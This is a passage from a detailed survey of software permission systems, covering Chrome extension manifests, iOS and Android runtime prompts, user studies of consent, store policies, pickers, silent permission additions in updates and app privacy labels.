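Without a permission system, all 27 extensions would have given the attacker the browser's full privileges. The manifest therefore kept 15 of them below the high level, even though the users who installed them may never have read it. It achieved much less for the other 12, since an attacker who can read every website can read the user's bank account. Carlini and colleagues didn't report whether these 12 needed such wide access. Some extensions do, such as one that translates any page the user visits, and a manifest that requests only the access they need still leaves an attacker with a lot of access.

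The researchers had expected developers who were careless about security to be careless about permissions too. Thirty-one of the 100 extensions had a vulnerability because the developer had ignored at least one of two simple precautions, such as loading data over an encrypted connection when one was available. Yet the 27 extensions with vulnerable cores requested permissions at a slightly lower rate than the other 73, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A large part of the explanation is probably that Chrome required every developer to declare permissions but left the precautions optional.

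Carlini and colleagues also compared permissions with stricter rules that would stop the attacks from working. Two bans in Chrome, one on scripts that arrived over unencrypted connections and one on scripts embedded in an extension's pages, would have prevented 47 of the 50 core vulnerabilities. Four fifths of the extensions would have needed changes to comply, but none would have lost a feature permanently. Google adopted a similar policy for Chrome 18, partly because of the study. Carlini and colleagues recommended permissions as a second line of defence, and warned platforms not to rely on them alone.

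## Permission prompts while the app is running, 2012 to 2021

In February 2012 a developer found that the iPhone app of Path, a social network, uploaded its users' address books to the company's servers without asking them. Seriot had shown two years earlier that any iPhone app could read the address book, but Path was well known and the press covered the story. Path apologised and deleted the data. Apple said that apps that took contacts without permission broke its rules, and that a future version of iOS would require the user's explicit approval.

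Apple released that version, iOS 6, in September 2012. When an app first tried to read the contacts, calendars, reminders or photos, the system now showed the user a runtime prompt, a dialog asking for permission, as it already did for location. If the user refused, the app got no contacts, so Apple no longer depended on its reviewers to catch apps that took contacts without asking, as Path had. It still depended on them to check what an app did with the contacts after the user agreed.

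iOS 6 also let developers put a sentence of their own inside the dialog to explain the request. Since iOS 10, released in 2016, Apple has required this purpose text, and an app that asks for a protected resource without it crashes. In a survey for *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* (2021), Shen and colleagues showed people the camera dialog of Prisma, an app that restyles photographs. Its purpose text promised "an ability to take pictures within the app and apply art filters to them". The survey asked whether iOS or the app's developer had written this, which is a fair thing to be unsure about when a developer's sentence appears in Apple's box. Purpose text is a declaration without enforcement. iOS can keep the camera from an app, but it can't check that the app does nothing except apply art filters.

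Google added runtime prompts three years later, in Android 6.0 in October 2015 (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, *Explanation Beats Context*, 2021). Developers still listed every permission in the manifest, but for permissions at the dangerous level, the listing now only allowed an app to ask. The app had to call `requestPermissions()`, which opened a system dialog, and the user could refuse one permission and keep using the app. The answer covered all of the app's later uses of that permission until the user changed it in the phone's settings. Google let developers decide when to ask and whether to explain the request. On Android, any explanation sits on a separate screen, which the app itself draws before the dialog or after a refusal.

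Not every Android user saw the new dialogs. Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) note in *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* that apps not updated for Android 6.0 could still list their permissions at installation. On phones upgraded from an earlier version, the dialogs appeared only for newly installed apps. In March 2017, only 34.1% of Android users had version 6.0 or later. Developers who preferred to get all permissions at once could keep the old system for some time by not updating their apps for 6.0. In late 2018, Google made the new model compulsory for new apps and updates.

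Android 6.0 still granted network access at installation, so a user who let a backup app read files had no say in where the app sent them.

### Why a phone cannot ask every time

A single answer that lasts indefinitely is a crude form of consent, and the obvious alternative is to ask at each use. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, measured how many prompts that would require. They modified Android 4.1 to record each time an app tried to access a permission-protected resource. In the autumn of 2014 they gave phones running this version to 36 people, who used them as their main phones for a week. The advertisement for the study didn't mention privacy or security.

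The phones recorded 27 million requests, more than 100,000 per person per day. Many were trivial. While out of the user's sight, apps most often checked whether the phone was online.

Felt and colleagues had argued in 2012 that a phone should grant most permissions automatically and show dialogs for only 12, including those for location, text messages, and call and browsing history. Wijesekera and colleagues counted 213 requests an hour per person for these 12 alone, or about one every 17 seconds.

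Even that rate appears to be low, because it seems to leave out permission checks that give the app no data, such as checking whether the phone has GPS. The study recorded 11,598 checks per person per day, of which 5,111 exposed data. Those 5,111 average 213 an hour, which matches the published rate. If every check triggered a prompt, the phone would have to prompt the user about every seven seconds.

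The user may also not be looking at the phone when an app makes a request. Of all 27 million requests, 60% came while the screen was off, and only a quarter came when the user had any visible sign that the app was running. Android showed an icon when an app used the GPS sensor, but apps could locate the phone in other ways, such as from nearby Wi-Fi networks. The icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests.

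At the end of the week, the participants looked at screenshots their phones had taken when an app used one of the 12 permissions. For each, the researchers named the data and asked whether the participant would have blocked the access, given the choice. Participants would have blocked 149 of the 423 requests (35%), and 30 of the 36 people would have blocked at least one. In just over half of the 149 cases, they said the app didn't seem to need the data. One wrote, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am."

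Blocking had no consequences for the participants in this exercise, because the access had already happened and no app could stop working. The 35% figure is therefore better evidence of surprise than of what people would do if they could actually block access. Surprise was enough to support the researchers' main argument. They thought asking every time was impossible and asking only the first time was inappropriate, because the first request might come while the user was looking at the app and the next thousand while the phone was in a pocket.

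### What a first answer misses

Suppose a user allows an app to read the phone's location to find nearby restaurants. The app can then also read the location for advertising, at night, with the screen off. The app and the permission haven't changed, so the phone doesn't ask again. The researchers explained what goes wrong here using the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the expectations of the setting where people gave it.

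Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, estimated how often users would refuse apps' requests for sensitive data. The 131 participants, from a research panel at the University at Buffalo, used phones with a modified Android 5.1 for an average of 32 days in early 2016. About once a day, the phone picked a request an app had just made for sensitive data and asked whether the user would have allowed it. The answer did not affect the app. Participants would have refused 60% of the 4,224 requests they were asked about.

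To simulate Android 6.0, the researchers treated a person's first answer for each pair of app and permission as a permanent rule and compared later answers with it. They also calculated how well the old install-time system would have matched people's answers. The table gives the median share of answers each system matched.

| | Everyone | People who varied their answers (47%) | People who almost always gave the same answer (53%) |
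|---|---|---|---|
| Grant everything at installation | 25.0% | 44.1% | 6.0% |
| Repeat the first answer | 84.6% | 64.5% | 93.3% |

On this measure, first-use prompts were far better than installation lists. But the overall figure is high in large part because half of the people refused nearly everything or allowed nearly everything, so almost any first answer predicted the rest well. For the other half, whose answers depended on whether the app was visible at the time, the first answer was wrong about a third of the time.

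The researchers regarded 84% as an upper limit because their simulation counted a first use only when data reached the app, whereas Android shows its dialog at the first request of any kind. In their earlier data, 79% of first requests revealed nothing sensitive. An Android user may therefore answer a location prompt when the app is only checking for a GPS sensor, and that answer then applies every time the app reads the location.

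They proposed that the phone predict the user's answers. Their classifier, of a standard type, used the kind of permission, whether the requesting app was visible, which app was on the screen, and how often the user had refused in similar circumstances. It was first trained on the answers of the other 130 participants. From those answers alone, it was right for a new user about two thirds of the time, which is worse than simply repeating the user's first answer. After 12 answers from the user, its accuracy reached 96.8%. The phone would ask the user when the classifier's confidence was low.

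Refusals had no consequences in that experiment, so people might have answered differently if apps had really lost the data. Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues (2018), in *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)*, tested this in 2017 with 37 people, who spent a week using phones running a modified Android 6.0 that enforced their refusals. Many apps crash when a phone withholds data they expect, so the modified system supplied harmless substitutes. An app denied the microphone received a recording of whale song, and an app denied the contacts saw only the entries it had created itself.

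These participants refused 24% of requests, compared with 60% in the earlier experiment. Real consequences may explain part of the drop, but the second study also covered more kinds of permission, and more than half of the earlier questions had concerned permission to see nearby Wi-Fi networks. A first answer matched later ones 80% of the time. In two thirds of the mismatches, an app received data the user wanted to keep from it, and in the rest it was refused data the user was willing to share.

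The introduction of the 2018 paper compares this 80% with 95% for prediction. The 95% comes from an analysis the researchers ran on a computer afterwards, using everyone's answers. The version that ran on the phones reached 90%, which still halved the errors. The researchers attribute the gap to how the phone version did its early training and expect that they could close it.

Accuracy is also a generous measure here. Because the participants allowed about three quarters of requests, a phone that granted everything would have agreed with them about three times in four. Refusals are a better test, because a permission system exists mainly to make them. The researchers calculated a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a method refuses most of the requests the user wants refused and few others. Repeating the first answer scored 0.45, the program on the phones 0.50, and the offline version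 0.51. Prediction was much better at recognising what people would allow than what they would refuse.

In the interviews afterwards, 31.4% of participants did not know that an answer applies to all later uses. Most of them believed it applied to only one session or one request. Four of the 37 participants thought the dialogs were meant to collect their information rather than protect it. One said, "When I see prompts, I feel like they want to know something about me."

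### How people answered real dialogs

These three experiments used special phones and questions that the researchers had chosen. Bonné and colleagues, three of whom worked at Google, studied Android's own dialogs. Their 157 American participants kept a survey app on their own phones for six weeks. When a participant allowed or refused a permission, the app often asked why moments later. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, used the same method and many of the same questions from November 2019 to May 2020. They recruited people through online advertisements in ten countries and regions on five continents.

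| | Bonné and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 157 | 1,719 |
| Length | 6 weeks | 30 days |
| Decisions recorded | 2,676 | 36,152 |
| Decisions per person per week | about 3 | about 5 |
| Refused | 16% | 16.7% |

The two refusal rates are close, even though the studies were three years apart and had very different participants. In the larger study, the rate varied by country from 12% in the United States to 33% in Hong Kong, where only 73 people took part. Participants in both studies had agreed to let an app watch their screens, and another 2,207 people left the larger study before the 30 days were up. Both studies therefore probably included few people who guard their privacy closely.

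One clear improvement with prompts was that more people refused permissions. Only a fifth of the Berkeley laboratory participants had ever cancelled an installation over permissions, whereas 49% of the people studied by Bonné and colleagues refused at least one permission in six weeks. The most common reasons, each given in about 40% of refusals, were that the app shouldn't need the permission, that it would probably work without it, and that the user could always grant it later. The last two suggest that people refuse a permission to see whether the app works without it, which the installation page never allowed.

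In the larger study, users made 8% of their permission decisions in the settings menu rather than in a dialog, and 40% of those decisions revoked a permission they had granted earlier.

In the smaller study, participants most often granted a permission because they wanted to use a particular feature, a reason they gave for 68% of grants. Trust in the developer came next, at 32%. Asking in the middle of a task seems to have had the effect its supporters hoped for, since people weighed the request against something they wanted to do.

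After 10% of grants, participants disagreed with the statement that they didn't mind giving the app access. At the end of the six weeks, Bonné and colleagues picked permissions that apps on participants' phones already held and asked how comfortable they would be if the app had the data. In 29% of cases, they answered "not at all comfortable".

The researchers interpret the gap between 10% and 29% mainly as the familiar difference between what people do and what they say about privacy. They also consider the wording as an explanation. The final survey asked, for example, about an app that could see the photos on the phone, while Android's dialog had requested access to storage, so some participants may have learned only then what they had agreed to. The survey also covered apps from before the study, so it may include permissions that came with an old-style installation and that the person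 had never seen a dialog about.

Cao and colleagues asked people after each decision whether they had expected the request. People refused 12.2% of the requests they had expected and 26.9% of those they had not. After 24% of grants, they said they would have preferred to give the permission only temporarily, and this was more common when they felt uneasy. Google was also introducing more limited grants. Android 10 let people limit location access to the time when they were using the app, and two thirds of those who granted location on Android 10 phones chose that limit. Android 11 added a one-time grant for location, the microphone and the camera.

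Under the old system, users could compare apps' permission lists before choosing one, even if few did. A prompt comes too late to help with that choice, because the user has already downloaded the app and wants to do something with it. After the move to prompts, permissions played a part in only 5% of the installations that Bonné and colleagues asked about, and in 2% the user had picked an app because it had fewer permissions than its rivals.

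### Whether people stopped reading

Android's designers chose to ask at installation because they feared habituation, which is the main argument for asking rarely. All of these researchers take it seriously, but none measured it directly, which would require following the same people to see whether their answers become more automatic as prompts accumulate.

The limited evidence is mixed. People approved about five requests in six, but this could be because most requests were reasonable rather than because people approved them without thinking. In the smaller study, 10% of grants and 13% of refusals were made partly to make the dialog go away, so impatient users don't always press "allow". Users also saw few prompts, and five decisions a week is a much smaller burden than 213 an hour.

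Location gives the most reason to suspect that people had grown used to the prompts. Bonné and colleagues had expected more refusals for it because people know it is sensitive, and they suggested that constant requests might have dulled the reaction. Over the next three years, the refusal rate for location among American participants fell from 15% to 8.5%. Refusals also fell for the camera and phone permissions, but they rose for text messages and for the calendar, where they went from 10% to 21.7%. If people had simply stopped reading dialogs, refusals should have fallen for every permission. Location requests may also have become more reasonable. It is hard to separate this effect from habituation, and designers of approval prompts for AI agents have the same difficulty.

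### Explanations and timing

Few developers explained their permission requests, although doing so seems an obvious way to help users decide. Elbitar and colleagues used a program to run nearly 8,000 popular Android apps between late 2018 and mid-2019 and found 2,569 permission requests. Just 16% came with an explanation, and about half of those explanations stated only that the app required the permission. About 70% of the requests appeared as soon as the app opened. The researchers warn that this figure is probably too high, because their program couldn't get past login screens and so missed requests deeper inside the apps.

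On real phones, explanations appeared to make people less likely to refuse permission requests. Cao and colleagues recorded the text that apps displayed just before a request and found that people refused 7.1% of the requests with an explanation and 15.4% of those without. The difference remained when they controlled for the app, the person and the kind of permission.

The refusal rates in this comparison count only answers to Android's dialog. Many explanation screens have a button such as "Not now", and if the user presses it, the app may never open that dialog. The researchers found 540 such refusals among the English-language explanations and left them out because the practice affected only 15% of apps. This is a sensible reason for ignoring them in the overall rate, but the 15% are the apps that explained their requests, which are the apps this comparison is about. The 7.1% refusal rate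 is based on 1,804 explained requests. Adding the 540 as refusals raises it to more than a quarter, well above the rate for unexplained requests. This estimate is rough, because one person may have pressed "Not now" several times for the same app. Even so, the published figure covers only people who got past the explanation, some of whom had already agreed once.

Elbitar and colleagues avoided this problem with an experiment. They built working imitations of 30 real apps, with four versions of each. The permission request came either at launch or when the app needed the data, with or without an explanation. Every explanation followed the same template, with the resource the app required and what it was for. Each of 473 people recruited online tried four different apps, one for each combination, with a goal in each, such as holding a conference call. They then reported whether they would grant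 the permission, how well informed and in control they felt, and how satisfied they were with the decision.

Explanations made people more willing to grant permissions and happier with their decisions, especially when the request came at launch, where a new user has little else to go on. Someone who has just pressed a button to scan a document can already see why the app needs the camera. Asking when the app needed the permission also raised the share of grants, with or without an explanation, but it made people happier with their decisions only when there was no explanation. The study found large differences between individuals and suggested a phone setting that would let users choose when they see requests and whether they see explanations.

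The participants were deciding about imitation apps that could not take anything from them, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than any forecast of how many real users would agree. The explanations were also true, because the researchers had worked out from each app's code and description why it needed the permission.

Outside the experiment, developers can write any explanation they like. Cao and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues of about 83,000 Android apps, in which fewer than a quarter gave explanations and a significant proportion of the stated purposes were wrong. Users have no way to tell when an explanation is false, and feeling better informed would then work against them. The evidence that explanations increase grants therefore suggests that they help honest developers and could also help dishonest ones. None of these studies tested whether people can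 spot an explanation that doesn't fit the app.

### What people thought they had allowed

Prompts appeared at a better time, but people still had to understand them. Shen and colleagues showed iPhone and Android users the wording of permission dialogs and asked them to tick everything an app could do if they agreed. Each person was asked about four randomly chosen permissions, so about 60 to 85 people on each system answered for each permission.

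Most participants understood the basic meaning of the permissions. About nine in ten, for example, knew that the contacts permission lets an app read the contacts. They were much less sure how far a permission extended, as this selection shows.

| Permission | Ability | Does the permission include it? | Android users who ticked it | iPhone users who ticked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts | Save new contacts | Yes | 33% | 41% |
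| Storage | Read other apps' photos and files | Yes | about half | not offered |
| Phone | Get the phone's unique ID | Yes | 24% | not offered |
| Camera | Read existing pictures and videos | No | 41% | 33% |
| Health (steps) | Read heart rate | No | not offered | 49% |

Some of the errors lead users to overestimate what a permission allows, and others to underestimate it. A user who overestimates a permission may refuse a harmless request, but underestimating is worse because the user agrees to something without knowing it. Two thirds of the Android users didn't realise that an app with access to their contacts could also add new ones, and three quarters didn't know that the phone permission let apps see a number that companies could use to recognise the device.

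Some of this confusion comes from Android bundling several abilities into one dialog, but that hardly explains the confusion about the storage dialog. That dialog asked whether to allow the app "to access photos, media, and files on your device", yet only about half of the people who read it concluded that the app could see photos belonging to other apps.

The camera permission had already confused people in the Berkeley survey of 2011, when apps needed no permission to see the photo library. Android later required the storage permission for the library, but four in ten Android users thought the camera permission gave access to it. Someone who believed this might deny an app the camera to protect their photos, then grant it storage.

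## Limits set by the mobile platforms, 2018 to 2026

Someone who wants to protect their photos but grants an app storage access has misunderstood the permission request, and better wording can prevent only some of these mistakes. From 2018 on, Google and Apple relied less on users' answers to these requests. Google began to decide which apps could ask for some kinds of data, and both companies introduced ways for apps to receive other data without asking for broad access.

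### Text messages and call logs

Google created the permissions for text messages and call logs so that users could choose their own messaging app or dialler. Many other apps requested them too, for example to read the verification codes that companies text to new customers. In October 2018, Google Play announced that only the user's default app for messages or calls could have the matching permission (Bankhead, 2018). Developers had 90 days to comply.

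Google also allowed exceptions. XDA Developers, a site about Android, listed caller ID, spam blocking and the copying of messages between devices, provided that the permission served a core feature and no alternative existed. Developers who wanted to keep the permission had to submit a declaration form. Bankhead (2019), in *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes*, described what Google's reviewers considered:

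- whether an average user would understand why this type of app needed full access
- how much the feature benefited users
- how important the permission was to the app's main function
- what risks would arise if every app with the same use had the data
- whether a narrower method would work

The form is still a developer's declaration, but unlike a manifest line, it explains what the access is for, and a reviewer judges that explanation. A user answering a permission dialog could hardly judge the risk from every similar app. Google announced in January 2019 that it would remove apps whose developers had not submitted the form.

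By April, the number of apps with access to this data had fallen by more than 98%, according to Samat (2019) in *Improving the update process with your feedback*. He wrote that the vast majority had switched to an alternative or dropped a minor function, but acknowledged that many users valued some of the lost features. The figure is Google's own and covers only two kinds of data. It is far larger than the third of apps that Stowaway flagged in 2011, but Google applied a stricter test by asking whether an app could manage without the permission.

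Developers complained that the form was unclear, that appeals took too long and that the decisions seemed automated. Samat replied that people reviewed every sensitive decision and that Google was hiring more reviewers.

Android 17, released in June 2026, also limits what an app receives after the user grants a permission. According to Android Developers, most apps built for this version do not get immediate access to one-time passwords in text messages, even if they hold the SMS permission.

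### Permissions that expire, and narrower storage

Android also let users grant permissions that did not last indefinitely. Solanki and colleagues note that Android 11 extended Android 10's "only while using the app" choice from location to the camera and microphone. Android 11 also has a one-time grant, labeled "Only this time" in the dialogs, which Android Developers describes as a temporary permission. With it, a user can share their location just to get directions once.

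Android 11 also began to withdraw permissions from apps that the user had stopped opening. 9to5Google reported that the feature covered location, the camera, contacts, files, the microphone and the phone, that it took effect after at least three months of disuse, and that Google was extending it to Android 6 to 10 through a Play services update. Publicly, Google said only "a few months", and a spokesperson confirmed to The Register (2021) that the company was vague on purpose so that developers could not game the limit. Android 12 also hibernates unused apps, which prevents them from running in the background or receiving push notifications.

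Withdrawal requires nothing from the user, so it also works for people who never look at their settings, but it does not affect apps they open every week. Developers can also ask users for an exemption. The Android Developers Blog (2021) provided code that opens the page where a user can switch off the restrictions, and suggested that developers first explain why the user should do so.

Google narrowed Android's storage permission, which had once let an app read everything in the phone's shared storage. Android 10 introduced scoped storage, which confines an app to particular files and folders, and Android 11 made it compulsory. Many users had never understood how far the storage permission reached, and scoped storage reduced the harm this misunderstanding could cause.

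### Pickers

Suppose a user wants to send one photograph through a chat app, and a permission dialog asks whether the app may read the photo library. The user must either let the app read every photo in the library or give up sending the picture.

With a picker, the user presses the app's button for adding a photo, and the app has the operating system open a window that shows the library. The system draws this window, and the app cannot read its contents. When the user taps a picture, the system passes that picture to the app. The app needs no permission for this, so the developer cannot request too much access. The user doesn't have to answer a permission prompt either, because choosing the picture shows both that they want to share something and what it is.

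*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) made the general case for this approach, proposing that a permission should follow from something the user does anyway. It objected to manifests because users had to decide out of context and the app then kept its access permanently. It objected to prompts because they seem pointless to someone who already means to grant access, which teaches people to ignore them. File pickers that worked this way already existed in experimental desktop systems, and Apple and Microsoft had recently adopted them for Mac OS X Lion and Windows 8. The paper extended the idea to the camera, location, the clipboard and other resources.

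Access control gadgets are buttons that the system draws inside an app's screen. When the user presses a camera gadget, the system takes the picture and gives it to the app. The app never controls the camera, so it cannot take a picture later, when the phone is pointing at something else.

The gadget is safe only if the press comes from a user who has seen the button. In this design, an app cannot draw on a gadget or cover part of it while it is active, and the system activates the gadget only after it has been fully visible in one place for 200 milliseconds. A developer can draw a fake camera button, but pressing it does not give the app access to the camera.

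The researchers also tested a weaker design, in which apps drew their own copy and paste buttons and the system displayed a button's true function beside the cursor. The 139 participants mostly followed the text on the buttons and fell for 87% of the attacks.

Roesner and colleagues went through the menus of 100 popular Android apps in November 2011 and examined 143 uses of protected resources to see how many apps could work with gadgets.

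| When the app needed the resource | Uses |
|---|---|
| Directly after an action by the user | 89 (62%) |
| On a schedule | 11 (8%) |
| At any time | 12 (8%) |
| For advertising or other side purposes | 11 (8%) |
| Unknown | 20 (14%) |

Only nine apps needed access that did not follow directly from something the user did. The researchers thought this could fall to five with a gadget for scheduled access and system components that display data without giving it to the app. The count depends on their judgement of what each app was for, and it may be somewhat off because they could not explain some uses. It fits Google's later experience with text messages, where most apps turned out not to need standing access.

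Backup apps are one of the harder cases. A user can choose a single folder to back up with a picker, but someone who wants every new photo copied each night won't open a picker each time. Roesner and colleagues listed regular backups among the uses that need a schedule.

Pickers also don't prevent some kinds of abuse. A malicious developer could use location gadgets as the circles in a game of tic-tac-toe, so that players share their location with each move. Roesner and colleagues argued that such a trick at least makes the malice obvious, whereas an app that requests too much access can pass as careless. They set aside what an app does with data once it has it. A picker gives the app less to leak, but the app can still send the chosen photo anywhere.

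They wanted to keep the manifest so that an app could declare to the system the most access it would ever need, but they thought users should not have to read it.

In the same year, Felt, Egelman and colleagues proposed guidelines in *How to Ask for Permission* for choosing how to grant each permission. A later study, *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android*, concluded that apps might not need separate dialogs for resources they use mostly in response to the user, and that background use should need its own authorisation.

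### Android 17 and the current iOS

Google introduced its photo picker with Android 13 in 2022, according to heise's *Android 17 gets new contact selection for more data protection*, and a similar picker for contacts arrived with Android 17. An app can ask for particular fields, such as email addresses, and limit how many contacts the user may choose. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Android Contact Picker*, the picker writes the selection to an intermediary and ties it to the requesting app's user ID. The app then receives an address where it can read the chosen fields for a limited time. A developer can copy the data in that time, and Android Developers advises saving it immediately.

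When Google's plans emerged in November 2025, Privacy Guides' *Android 17 will include a native 'Contact Scopes' feature* (2025) pointed out that the picker was optional, so developers could keep requesting the whole address book. GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, already had a similar function that worked with all existing apps. Android 17 partly addresses the gap by sending some older types of contact request to the new picker. According to Malwarebytes' *Android 17 ends all-or-nothing access to your contacts*, an updated Play policy will also make the picker or Android's sharing menu the main route to contacts and reserve the full permission for apps that cannot function without it. As with text messages, most apps adopt the narrower method only once the store requires it.

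Malwarebytes also describes a new location button that lets an app ask for the user's location when it is relevant, which sounds much like the location gadget of 2012. While some changes in Android 17 remove a permission question, another requires apps built for it to have permission to reach other devices on the local network.

Apple has also narrowed app permissions. Its developer talk *What's new in privacy* (2024) describes a change in iOS 18 that lets users share some contacts and withhold the rest. The talk also describes a single step for connecting accessories, which replaces several prompts. An app for a wireless camera, for example, needs both Bluetooth and the camera's Wi-Fi hotspot, and it used to need broad permissions to get them. Now the user pairs the camera in one tap, and the app cannot discover devices that have never been paired with it.

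In iOS 27, the current version, users who let an app read their health data must now choose between sharing the past 30 days and sharing their whole history, and either choice includes all future data. In *iOS 27 Health permissions*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer argues that this adds little privacy because a 30-day grant becomes a grant of the full history after thirty days. That is an overstatement, because records from before the 30-day window stay closed to the app, but the app's own record does grow for as long as the user keeps the app.

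The same developer worried that features would silently stop working. An app limited to 30 days of data might show empty charts, and users would blame the app rather than a choice they had made on the first day. Another developer replied that a function in iOS 27 seems to reveal the limit. Even so, it is a problem that users choose the limit before they know what the app does with older data.

### Permissions added by updates

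In 2011, Android did not automatically update an app whose new version requested more permissions. Android now sorts runtime permissions into groups such as contacts, storage and SMS, and an update can add a permission without notice if the user has already granted another in the same group. For example, if a user lets an app read text messages to find login codes, and a later version also requests permission to send messages, Android grants it without asking. Google does this to reduce prompt fatigue, since one answer for a whole group means fewer dialogs.

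*Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers took 19.3 million app files from AndroZoo, a research archive that covers Google Play and other stores, and compared the manifests of successive versions from 2013 to 2025. Of the 2,244,575 apps with several versions, 381,026 (17%) had at some point added a permission from a group in which they already requested another. These apps added 928,452 permissions, about 2.4 each, and the storage, location and phone groups accounted for 94.5% of the additions.

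The 17% is an upper estimate of lost consent, because a manifest lists what an app requests, not what users granted, and some users would have refused the whole group. For 22.77% of the apps with additions, the two versions came from different stores and may have been regional variants rather than successive updates. The pattern persisted when Akanji and colleagues separately checked the apps found only on Google Play.

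Some additions also gave the app nothing new. The most common, with 177,685 cases, was permission to read shared storage in an app that could already write to it. Solanki and colleagues note that Android gives read access to any app that declares the write permission. Other additions mattered more. In 26,430 cases, an app that could already read the phone's state gained the ability to make calls, and in 1,057 cases, an app that could read text messages gained the ability to send them.

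The number of apps gaining permissions this way peaked at about 22,000 a year around 2016 and was between 500 and 2,700 a year from 2022 to 2024. These counts must cover only part of the data, because even thirteen years at the peak rate would give fewer than 300,000 apps. Additions to the SMS and call log groups fell by 80% between 2017 and 2020, after Google introduced its store rule and Android 9 moved call logs out of the phone group.

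The researchers also asked whether malware used the mechanism more than other apps did. They counted an app as malware if at least 20 antivirus engines on VirusTotal, a scanning service, flagged one of its versions. The odds that a flagged app gained permissions this way were 1.35 times the odds for other apps. Other cut-offs between 2 and 39 engines gave odds ratios from 1.24 to 2.67.

Malware may simply request more permissions, which gives it more chances to add to a group. When the researchers took this into account, the ratio fell to 1.05.

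| Permissions the app requested | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 0.93 |
| 9 to 12 | 0.78 |
| 13 to 23 | 0.70 |
| 24 or more | 2.06 |
| All apps, adjusted for the number of permissions | 1.05 |

Akanji and colleagues describe the rates in the first three rows as comparable, but in their figures for those rows, malware gained permissions less often than other apps. The link holds only for apps that request a great many permissions. Even without the adjustment, more than 98% of the apps that gained permissions this way were not malware, so the mechanism is mainly a weakness in how Android handles consent, which attackers only occasionally use.

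To confirm that the current system still worked this way, the researchers wrote test apps for each of the nine permission groups and ran them on Android 16 phones. They granted each app one permission, then installed an update that requested another from the same group. In all nine groups, Android granted the new permission without a dialog or notification. If Android 17 keeps this rule, it would also apply to the new local network permission, which belongs to the same group as Bluetooth. Chrome, by contrast, warns users when an extension's update adds to the list of websites it can access.

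Researchers have also found apps that obtain protected data without holding the permission for it.

Akanji and colleagues then built an app that notifies the user when an update adds a permission to a group the user has already granted, using only functions that Android offers to every developer. They ran it for 96 days on one Pixel 7 phone with 214 apps. It recorded 23 such additions in 13 apps, or about one notification every four days. Three of the 13 apps had more than a billion installations each. From the rates in their archive, the researchers estimated that a person with 80 apps would see about 1.5 notifications a week.

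The trial shows that Google could tell users about these changes without interrupting them often. It had no participants, so it cannot show whether people would read or understand the notices, and few people read Android's installation page. A user who objected also could not refuse only the new permission. For example, Android's settings have a single switch for photos and videos, so blocking an app's access to videos also blocks its access to photos.

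## Privacy labels written by app developers, 2020 to 2026

Permissions, pickers and storage limits control which data an app can get from a phone, but they do little to control the app sending that data to its developer or an advertising company. In December 2020 Apple began asking developers to describe this themselves in a privacy label, a summary in the App Store of the data an app collects. Google Play added a similar Data safety section in 2022.

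A privacy label doesn't give an app any permissions. A backup app works the same if its developer deletes every line of its label, just as an agent's tool works the same with a false read-only hint. Privacy labels are the closest phone precedent for unenforced tool annotations, and researchers have compared thousands of labels with what the apps do.

### What developers have to state

Both stores ask which kinds of data an app collects and why, but they sort the answers differently.

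| | Apple's label | Google's Data safety section |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of data | 32, in 14 groups | 38, in 14 groups |
| Main distinction | Used to track the user, linked to the user, or not linked to the user | Collected by the app, or shared with third parties |
| Purposes | Six to choose from, such as analytics or app functionality | A fixed list |

Google also asks whether users can decline to provide the data and whether the app encrypts it.

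Apple counts data as collected if it leaves the phone and someone keeps it for longer than the immediate task requires, as Koch, Wessels and colleagues explain in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022). By this definition, a backup app that stores tax papers on its developer's server collects them. An honest label would list them, but an Android manifest has no entry for declaring this kind of collection.

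The developer must also declare what data other companies collect through the app. Most apps contain software development kits (SDKs), ready-made code from other companies that shows advertisements, counts users or reports crashes. A developer can build an SDK into an app without knowing all the data it sends.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022) report in *Lalaine* that Apple states it has not verified the labels. In 2021 an Apple spokesperson said that the company conducts routine audits and may reject updates or remove apps if developers don't correct their labels, according to CPO Magazine. Google reviews each Data safety form before it approves an app, according to Khedkar, Soliman and Schlichtig (2026) in *Challenges in Android Data Disclosure*. It can also block updates or remove an app when it finds a discrepancy. But Khatun and Bello (2026) write in *Disclosure Divergence* that nobody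 systematically checks at scale whether the forms match what apps do.

### Comparing labels with network traffic

Within two months of the launch, a Washington Post columnist found false labels and reported them in *I checked Apple’s new privacy ‘nutrition labels.’ Many were false* (Fowler, 2021). He downloaded a game called Satisfying Slime Simulator, whose label read "Data not collected", and found that it sent information to Facebook, Google and other companies, including a way to track his phone. About one in three of the apps he tried were falsely labelled as collecting no data, according to AppleInsider's *Many App Store 'nutrition labels' have false information, report says*. He spot-checked a small number of apps, so the figure is not an estimate for the whole store.

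Daring Fireball (2021), a blog about Apple, replied that Apple could not practically verify every label. It noted that the US Food and Drug Administration doesn't verify nutrition labels either, and argued that companies report accurately because they fear penalties and bad publicity. This argument depends on someone catching false labels.

Koch and colleagues showed that a small team could check what data apps send. They took the top 100 apps in each of 22 categories, 1,687 apps after removing duplicates, and ran each for one minute, without interacting with it, on an iPhone 8 with its software restrictions removed. They had planted 18 pieces of data on the phone, such as a made-up device name, and searched the outgoing traffic for them.

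At least 276 apps, 16% of the sample, sent data missing from their labels. But about 640 of the apps in the sample had no label yet, because Apple required one only when a developer submitted a new app or an update. Among the roughly 1,000 apps with a label, more than a quarter sent undeclared data. The true rate was probably higher, since the test never got past an app's opening screen and could recognise only data that the app had not disguised. Many of the omissions were minor, though. The planted item that apps sent most often was the operating system version, which reveals little about a person, and 153 apps failed to declare it.

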